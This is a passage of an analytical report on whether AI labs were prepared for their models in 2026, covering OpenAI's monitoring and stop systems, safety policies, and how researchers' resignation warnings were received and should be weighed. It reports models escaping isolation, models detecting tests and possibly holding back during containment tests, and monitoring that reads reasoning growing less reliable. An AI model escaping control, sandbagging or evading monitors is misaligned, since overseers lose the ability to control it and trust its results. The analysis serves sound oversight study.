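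OpenAI loosens the limits on a model once staff start to use it for their ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. The model must first pass a safety review and alignment tests. After that, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. But when OpenAI explains why it isolates models during research, it acknowledges that alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm.

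Checking the work is harder because there is so much of it. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. No group of people could read all of that. Under the system OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimated that this uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. (This is not the fifth of OpenAI's total computing power that it promised to Jan Leike's team.)

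OpenAI says that before the summer it did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It now monitors all use of its frontier models in research and by its own staff, but some of that monitoring still consists of reading what the models write about their reasoning, a method Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

The September incident shows how long it used to take to stop a job. The monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI had told its teams in August to pause a job if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, they missed the limit by about two hours.

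A central system at OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, regardless of what the researchers' own programs are doing. Output also stops if the central system fails. This is a great improvement, but with 10,000 agents running, 35 seconds still amounts to about 97 hours of agents' work. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

None of this determines who gives the order, or when. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It similarly found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Under OpenAI's November rules, the advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That is more supervision than a product team would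 choose for itself, but it does not give the advisory group a final veto.

### The case that the labs are better prepared than in 2024

These safeguards are the best argument, though not the only one, that preparation has improved since Brundage left. A model from October 2024 would be very unlikely to escape OpenAI's present controls.

Written safety policies have spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of nine companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company requires stronger safeguards. Some voluntary practices are also becoming law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice.

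The thresholds have had some effect. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached Critical, its top level for hacking ability. Much of the work on Astra then had to wait until it could move to more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this was the first model the company placed at that level, which meant stronger safeguards. It would be hard to judge whether a company meant to enforce a threshold that no model had ever crossed.

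However, the Index panel thought the policies were hard to enforce. Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. While writing fuller policies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain limits.

Safety cases may prove more useful. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in aviation and nuclear power already write them. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead, where Brundage thought it belonged when he criticised OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety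 cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. So far OpenAI has published guidelines for what such a case should contain.

Outsiders also see more than they used to. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, each published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its range of outside testing, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+. The labs still choose which outsiders to let in and what those outsiders may publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's later study.

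This evidence is enough to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are better prepared than they were in October 2024, in the sense that they could now handle the models of that time far more safely. It is much less clear whether they are better prepared for their present models.

### Whether safeguards are keeping up

*"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum, records that Anthropic got the top grade, a C, in the first Index in late 2024, while the other five companies got a D+ or lower. About 20 months later, the top grade was a C+. Over the same period, the length of the tasks AI can complete grew 32-fold if it doubled every four months.

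This comparison is weak evidence against the labs, because the two scales have nothing in common. Nobody knows how many letter grades the labs should have improved to match a 32-fold increase in task length. The graders may also have expected more from the labs as the models improved, in which case a steady grade would mean the labs were keeping pace.

Incident counts are hard to compare over time because OpenAI now monitors more of its models' work, searches for unreported misbehaviour, and lets any employee propose an incident for publication. The number of known incidents would rise even if the models behaved no worse. Comparing each model's behaviour with the previous one's doesn't help either, because a better-behaved model can also be more capable of harm. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra is also the model that reached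 the Critical level for hacking.

OpenAI's practice of having its strongest models try to break its own containment is more promising, because the test gets harder as the models improve. If the company published how often the models succeeded, outsiders could see whether containment was keeping up with them. The result wouldn't measure alignment, and a model that held back during the test could make containment look stronger than it is.

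One can also ask whether a safeguard was in place before the ability that made it necessary, a cruder test that needs no common scale.

| Case | What came first |
|---|---|
| The July break-in at Hugging Face | The ability. OpenAI strengthened isolation and widened monitoring afterwards |
| Internet access in September | The ability. Monitoring caught it, but the extra blocks and the faster stop came later |
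| Astra's public release | The safeguards, since OpenAI held back much of the work on Astra and strengthened its protections before release |
| Anthropic's delayed model | The safeguards, if Anthropic keeps to its plan |

On this evidence, the labs do better when they release a model than while they are developing it. This is worrying because the systems that Brundage and Coxon feared most would work inside the labs before any customer saw them. Four cases are not many, and the table is biased towards failure, since a safeguard that worked would seldom make the news. Still, two escapes from isolation within three months suggest that OpenAI's models were improving faster than its ability to contain them during the summer of 2026. Its controls have caught up somewhat since then.

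The evidence more clearly suggests that the labs are falling behind on alignment. Hubinger and Pachocki both describe it as an unsolved problem, and one of the main tools for noticing when a model has gone wrong is becoming less effective as models grow more capable. No pause so far has been long enough to change that.

Anthropic's delay is the most informative case to watch, because the company has stopped before training a model instead of after losing control of one. If Anthropic starts the run in January without explaining what it had been waiting for, outsiders will learn much less from the delay, because they won't be able to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company had just waited as long as it could.

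## How the warnings were received and whether leaving makes them credible

Few people read risk reports or auditors' reviews. Most people who have heard that AI companies are unprepared probably learned it from a headline or a post on X about a resignation. The audiences for three of these warnings differed much more than the warnings themselves. Brundage's departure made the technology news in 2024, Sharma's puzzled people in February 2026, and Coxon's was world news that September.

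### The headlines about Brundage

The headlines about Brundage's statement on readiness omitted that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute it and that he left open whether anyone was on track to be ready in time.

Dixit (2024), in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, reported the story for the Indian magazine Business Today under a headline that ended "says no company is ready for AGI". The subheading put quotation marks around a sentence Brundage had not written, "The world isn't ready for AGI and neither is OpenAI", and added that it exposed "fault lines within the AI giant". That phrase implies disagreement, but Brundage had just said he didn't expect any. The article itself was more careful and quoted his actual words.

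Futurism also quoted the sentence accurately. But it reported Brundage as saying he had shared his outlook with the leadership, when he had written that the leadership would not find it controversial. An employee can share an outlook with a boss who rejects it, so readers could easily have pictured Brundage as a lone dissenter. The story included his objection to treating AGI as all or nothing but left out his distinction between being unready and being off track.

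Other outlets led with the departure. A CNBC story, republished as NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, was mainly about the team, though its summary mentioned that Brundage expected his research to have more impact outside. Meyer's headline in Fortune called him "yet another AI safety expert". The "another" in these headlines was accurate, but it encouraged readers to assume that Brundage had left for the same reasons as Leike five months earlier, although the reasons he gave were mostly different.

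A headline has room for about a dozen words, so headlines had to leave out some of the qualifications. The omission matters here because the qualifications make the warning read more like a progress report than an accusation. Lovely reprinted them in full in Obsolete and still found them "less than reassuring", which is a fair reaction.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk and long-time collaborator of Brundage, tweeted that Brundage's leaving was the "end of an era", and Lovely described a flood of good wishes from AI figures who rarely agree. These tributes to Brundage did not necessarily endorse his claim. TIME reported that policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as "marketing hype" or a vague metaphor, though the magazine suggested a recent Senate hearing might have begun to change that. Senator Josh Hawley credited former insiders with having less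 of a vested interest than company executives.

### Sharma's "cryptic" letter

Sharma's letter drew roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike's 2024 thread drew 6.1 million views.

Many readers didn't know what to make of the letter. Briefly ran the headline *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* and called the farewell "poetry-laden". Seven months later, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) recalled "a minor stir" over a researcher who had quit to pursue a poetry degree. The letter made so few definite claims that journalists had hardly any qualifications to leave out.

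The rudest response, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It*, also had the most substance. It argued that Sharma's team had studied whether Claude would answer dangerous questions when people used the product as intended, whereas a security team would have questioned the intended use itself and asked what happens next. On this view, what Anthropic called "safety" was closer to academic quality testing. If that is right, Sharma had a narrower view of the dangers than his title suggested. The criticism has less bearing on his remark that staff at Anthropic face pressure to set aside what matters most, because he could have seen that pressure from almost any job there.

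### Coxon's audience

Coxon's post had 159 million views when Newton wrote about it roughly two days later, and Hubinger's reply had 41 million. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). That probably overstates the number of people, because X counts views and one person can account for several. Still, the post had about 160 times as many views as Sharma's letter did over a similar period.

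Coxon's story also changed as people retold it. The headline *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) attributed one man's phrase to researchers in general. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) called Coxon a safety researcher, although his job had been to make models more capable.

A week after the resignation, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk had surged since Coxon's post. They said the companies' chief executives had increased that attention further by calling for a slowdown. Kahn thought the warnings had dominated the world's news for a week. Before that, when politicians discussed regulating AI at all, they had mostly talked about issues such as jobs, education and electricity bills.

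Americans and their politicians talked much more about AI risk after Coxon's post, but he can't have been the one who persuaded most Americans that AI might be catastrophic. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, eleven months before he resigned. In it, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of it. Americans kept using AI despite these fears, and 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

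### What followed the post and what it caused

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, saying it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". But Trahan had introduced a bill on advanced AI before Coxon posted, and much else that people might credit to him had also begun by then.

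The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered events from that summer: the escapes of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the letter on pacing, and nationwide protests in July against data centres. After the Hugging Face break-in, House Democrats wrote to both companies demanding answers about rogue agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. *AISN #75* had earlier reported that Anthropic wanted the industry to have an option to slow down or pause.

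| What followed Coxon's post | What had come before it |
|---|---|
| On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development | A bill like this takes more than a day to prepare, and Lichtenberg describes Sanders as having been working on it |
| On 10 September news came out that Senator Hawley had opened an investigation | It concerned the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Hawley called OpenAI's handling of it "reckless", as Newton reports |
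| On 11 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown | He hinted to Fortune that talks between the labs were already under way, according to Kahn |
| On 12 September Dario Amodei published his plan for pacing | Anthropic had asked for the option to slow down in June |

The post may still have had an effect. Without it, Altman and Amodei might have said the same things a month later and to fewer people. Kahn thinks the warnings from current and departing staff prompted executives and politicians to respond, which fits how soon the responses followed the warnings.

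Leike and Sharma gave similar warnings when they resigned at calmer times, and relatively few people noticed. The break-in at Hugging Face led to letters and pauses, but not to a week of worldwide discussion of extinction. That subject took over the news only after Coxon's resignation, which followed the break-in. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face incident and AI's success with the Navier–Stokes equations had since dried out. Coxon's post probably affected the timing and size of the reaction, but most of the reasons for it already existed, and another event that autumn might have set off a similar one.

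Lichtenberg also cites Americans' turn against data centres as a cause, though it has little to do with extinction. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Someone who already resents the industry over an electricity bill may be more willing to believe it is reckless in other ways.

He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people hear it repeated. This happens to true claims as readily as to false ones, so the 159 million views are no evidence of whether Anthropic is prepared.

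Later events are even harder to trace to one man. At the end of September, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, but governments have many reasons to talk to one another. In October, it reported that six companies had signed an accord with the White House.

### The charge of hype

The main objection to all such warnings, that they are a distraction or a bluff, predates the nine statements. In May 2023, executives and researchers signed a short public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded by accusing "AI bros" of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias (Goudarzi, 2023). Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes the media theorist Douglas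 Rushkoff, who thought the signatories were in effect saying "hold me back!" and called this "a form of bluffing".

The objection was still common in 2026. Axios reported that critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would help the leading companies. Two days after Coxon resigned, Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, doubted the companies' talk of restraint but accepted that some of the worries were legitimate.

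Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers three versions of the charge clearly false: that companies want to sell a powerful product, to distract from present harms, or to get the government to shut out their competitors. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is not neutral. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. He also found that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

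David Krueger, one of the experts behind the AI Safety Index, gave Canadian parliamentarians the same answer. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he said that these concerns go back decades, but conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Talk of danger may not be good promotion, however. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, argues that such admissions make people more anxious, and an anxious public may prefer to shut AI down.

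These replies show fairly conclusively that the companies did not invent the worry. Executives may still use it for their own ends, since a sincere belief can also be convenient. The survey is also about how dangerous AI might be, not how well the labs have prepared.

Deutscher reports that Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher, proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity. If the company really believes that AI could kill everyone, Azhar wrote, the risk should appear in the document it files before selling shares. Leaving the risk out would count heavily against Anthropic's sincerity, but including it would prove little, because lawyers put nearly every conceivable danger into such documents. Altman's remarks to Fortune are slightly better evidence. Kahn reports that Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, partly because of concern about the safety of its latest models.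 It would be strange to talk up the danger to raise the share price and then use it as a reason not to sell. But Altman also hinted that the business wasn't ready, so safety may have been just the more flattering of his reasons.

#### Why the charge fits the leavers less well

An executive who talks about building something terrifyingly powerful may be promoting the product, but a researcher who complains that his team couldn't get enough computing power is not. Bender wanted people to look at what the companies actually do, which is what Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson described.

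The writer Gary Marcus thinks AI is less impressive than its makers do, but he shares the concern about readiness. Four days before Coxon resigned, he wrote in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) that he was not afraid of imminent AGI and that the Hugging Face incident was not quite as bad as it seemed. He still wanted OpenAI paused, because he thought the company lacked good judgement and could no longer be trusted.

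Brundage anticipated this objection in his farewell post, where he said he looked forward to being independent partly because people often dismiss claims of urgency as hype when they come from industry. This is a sensible reason to leave, but if resigning makes a person more believable, someone who wants to be a professional campaigner could also resign to help their career. Brundage, Kokotajlo and Chughtai all went to nonprofits whose donors presumably take the risks of AI seriously.

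The suspicion that leavers raise alarm for personal gain is reasonable, but it doesn't explain much. Brundage had worked on AI policy for years, so he didn't need a new alarm to justify continuing. Sharma's interest in poetry is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from fear. People who believe a danger is serious also tend to take jobs working on it, so an honest leaver and a calculating one would often end up in similar jobs.

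### What the leavers gave up

Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. According to Lovely, OpenAI had since at least 2019 required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to disparage the company or disclose its secrets, or they could lose equity they had already earned. For many of them, this was the vast majority of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that Alexander puts at $2 million. He gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, whose story made the terms public in May 2024. OpenAI then dropped them, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

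People questioned Coxon's motives almost at once. On the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, wrote that the story had become "a lot more complicated". But in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, and frightening talk about AI could raise its value too. However, he had also told a hundred million or more viewers that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to help his investment.

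Kokotajlo's sacrifice is better evidence than Coxon's because he risked money he had already earned so that he could speak freely. Coxon lost his Anthropic equity by leaving early, and would have lost it even if he had said nothing.

People who leave also lose their access to models that the public can't see, and that access was why Axios thought it reckless to ignore their warnings. Brundage's direct knowledge of OpenAI, for example, ends in October 2024.

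### Agreement from people who stayed

Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Besides Hubinger and Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Fortune (2026) made the same comparison and noted that most public criticism of this kind had previously been about OpenAI.

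Current employees still have equity and a salary, so it is easier to accuse them of hype than to accuse Coxon of it, but nobody can attribute their warnings to a grudge. People may want to justify their decision to leave or stay, but neither motive explains well why a former and a current employee would both say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger's support didn't reflect a new view, though. Newton, citing the Washington Post, notes that Hubinger had been saying such things for years and in a 2022 talk had described an AI murdering people. So he wasn't echoing Coxon, which makes his view more useful as a second opinion. But he already feared extinction before 2026, so that fear can't have come from anything he saw at Anthropic that year.

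### How much one warning should change a reader's mind

A small calculation helps here, with invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the labs are badly unprepared and that they are not. Suppose also that a particular leaver would give a warning with probability 0.6 if the labs were badly unprepared, and with probability 0.3 if they weren't. After hearing the warning, the reader should think:

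P(unprepared | warning) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The warning has raised the reader's probability that it is true from one half to two thirds. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the chance that leavers would give the warning if it were true, 0.6, and the chance that they would give it if it were false, 0.3. Critics who call the warning hype are disputing that ratio. If leavers would say much the same thing either way, the two chances might be 0.6 and 0.55, and the reader's probability would rise only to 0.52.

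Giving up money makes a warning more credible, though perhaps by less than people suppose. If 0.1 of each original figure represents leavers who would warn for their own advantage, whether or not the labs were prepared, and the loss of equity deters all of them, the figures fall to 0.5 and 0.2. The reader's probability that the labs are unprepared is then 0.71 instead of 0.67. The remaining 0.2 in the second figure represents people who sincerely but mistakenly believe the labs are unprepared, and who would also give up their equity.

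#### Why a second warning adds less

If a second leaver formed a view independently and gave the same warning, the reader's probability would rise to 80%. By the same arithmetic, nine independent warnings would raise it to 99.8%, but nine farewell messages don't justify that much confidence.

Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage, Campbell and Adler all worked at OpenAI in the same years, so their warnings are not independent. Colleagues read the same papers and hear the same rumours. Suppose the second person to leave has an even chance of adopting the first one's view, and otherwise judges alone, with a 0.6 probability of warning if the labs are unprepared and 0.3 if they aren't. After a first warning, the probability of a second would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the labs were unprepared and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if they weren't. These probabilities are so close that the second warning adds little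 evidence.

| What the reader has learned | Probability that the labs are badly unprepared |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| One leaver gave a warning | 0.67 |
| Two did, independently | 0.80 |
| Two did, and the second had an even chance of copying the first | 0.71 |
| Two did, and the second was certain to copy the first | 0.67 |
| One gave a warning and another, judging independently, said nothing | 0.53 |

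Coxon's most quoted sentence reported what people building AI believe, and Hubinger is one of those people. When Hubinger confirmed it, he showed that Coxon had reported his colleagues fairly. But a reader who treats the two statements as separate opinions counts Hubinger's twice.

The academics in Alexander's survey are useful because a warning from outside the circle adds more than one from inside it. However, many of them have read the same arguments as the people at the labs, and few can have seen the labs' safeguards.

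#### The people who said nothing

The last row of the table counts silence as evidence, and with these numbers it nearly cancels a warning. But few leavers make any public statement, so silence should count for much less. If the chance of a warning is 0.06 when the labs are badly unprepared and 0.03 when they aren't, a single warning still raises the reader's estimate to 0.67, because the ratio of the two chances is the same. Each silent leaver then lowers the estimate only slightly, and it takes about 22 of them to cancel one warning.

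There may well have been that many. Lovely checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found that 24 of the 29 authors who were at OpenAI at the time had left by October 2024. Not all of them were silent. They include Amodei, who left to start a rival, and Jeffrey Wu, one of the eight researchers Kokotajlo had named as leaving. Wu left in July 2024 and might have been counted as silent in August, but in September he told Vox that AI companies have an incentive "to disregard some of the costs and risks of AI deployment".

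OpenAI's old terms make silence even harder to interpret. Before May 2024, leavers who thought the company was dangerously unprepared had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, and those who thought it was doing fine had no warning to give. Both would probably have said nothing, so we can infer very little from their silence. A statement that the company's preparations were good would be more informative if it came from someone who left today and was free to criticise them.

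When many people leave, at least one is likely to give a warning whether or not the labs are badly unprepared. With the lower figures and 100 independent departures, the chance is 99.8% if they are and 95% if they aren't. News that somebody has quit an AI company with a warning is therefore, on its own, almost no evidence that the labs are badly unprepared. It would be far more useful to know what share of leavers give a warning and whether that share is rising, but nobody seems to publish such a count.

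### Which part of a statement to trust

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, but in the interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". This admission is probably the most reliable thing he has said about Anthropic's conduct, because it concerns his own experience, weakens his case, and could have been contradicted by several hundred colleagues. He also said that models detecting when people are testing them was now "just a daily fact" of the work, something a pretraining researcher would notice.

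People seldom report something from their own job that didn't happen, partly because their colleagues would object. If a departing researcher would describe a shortage of computing power with probability 0.6 when there was one and 0.05 when there wasn't, a reader who initially gave the shortage a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.92. For a claim about a rival lab or humanity's wisdom, the probability of making the claim when it is false must be much higher than 0.05, since the speaker could easily be wrong without ever finding out.

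Leike's account of his team's computing power, Campbell's remark that she had nowhere to continue her work and Robinson's description of the launches he worked on deserve more trust than the same people's wider conclusions. Those conclusions may be correct, but an outsider could argue for them just as well, so resigning makes them neither more nor less credible.
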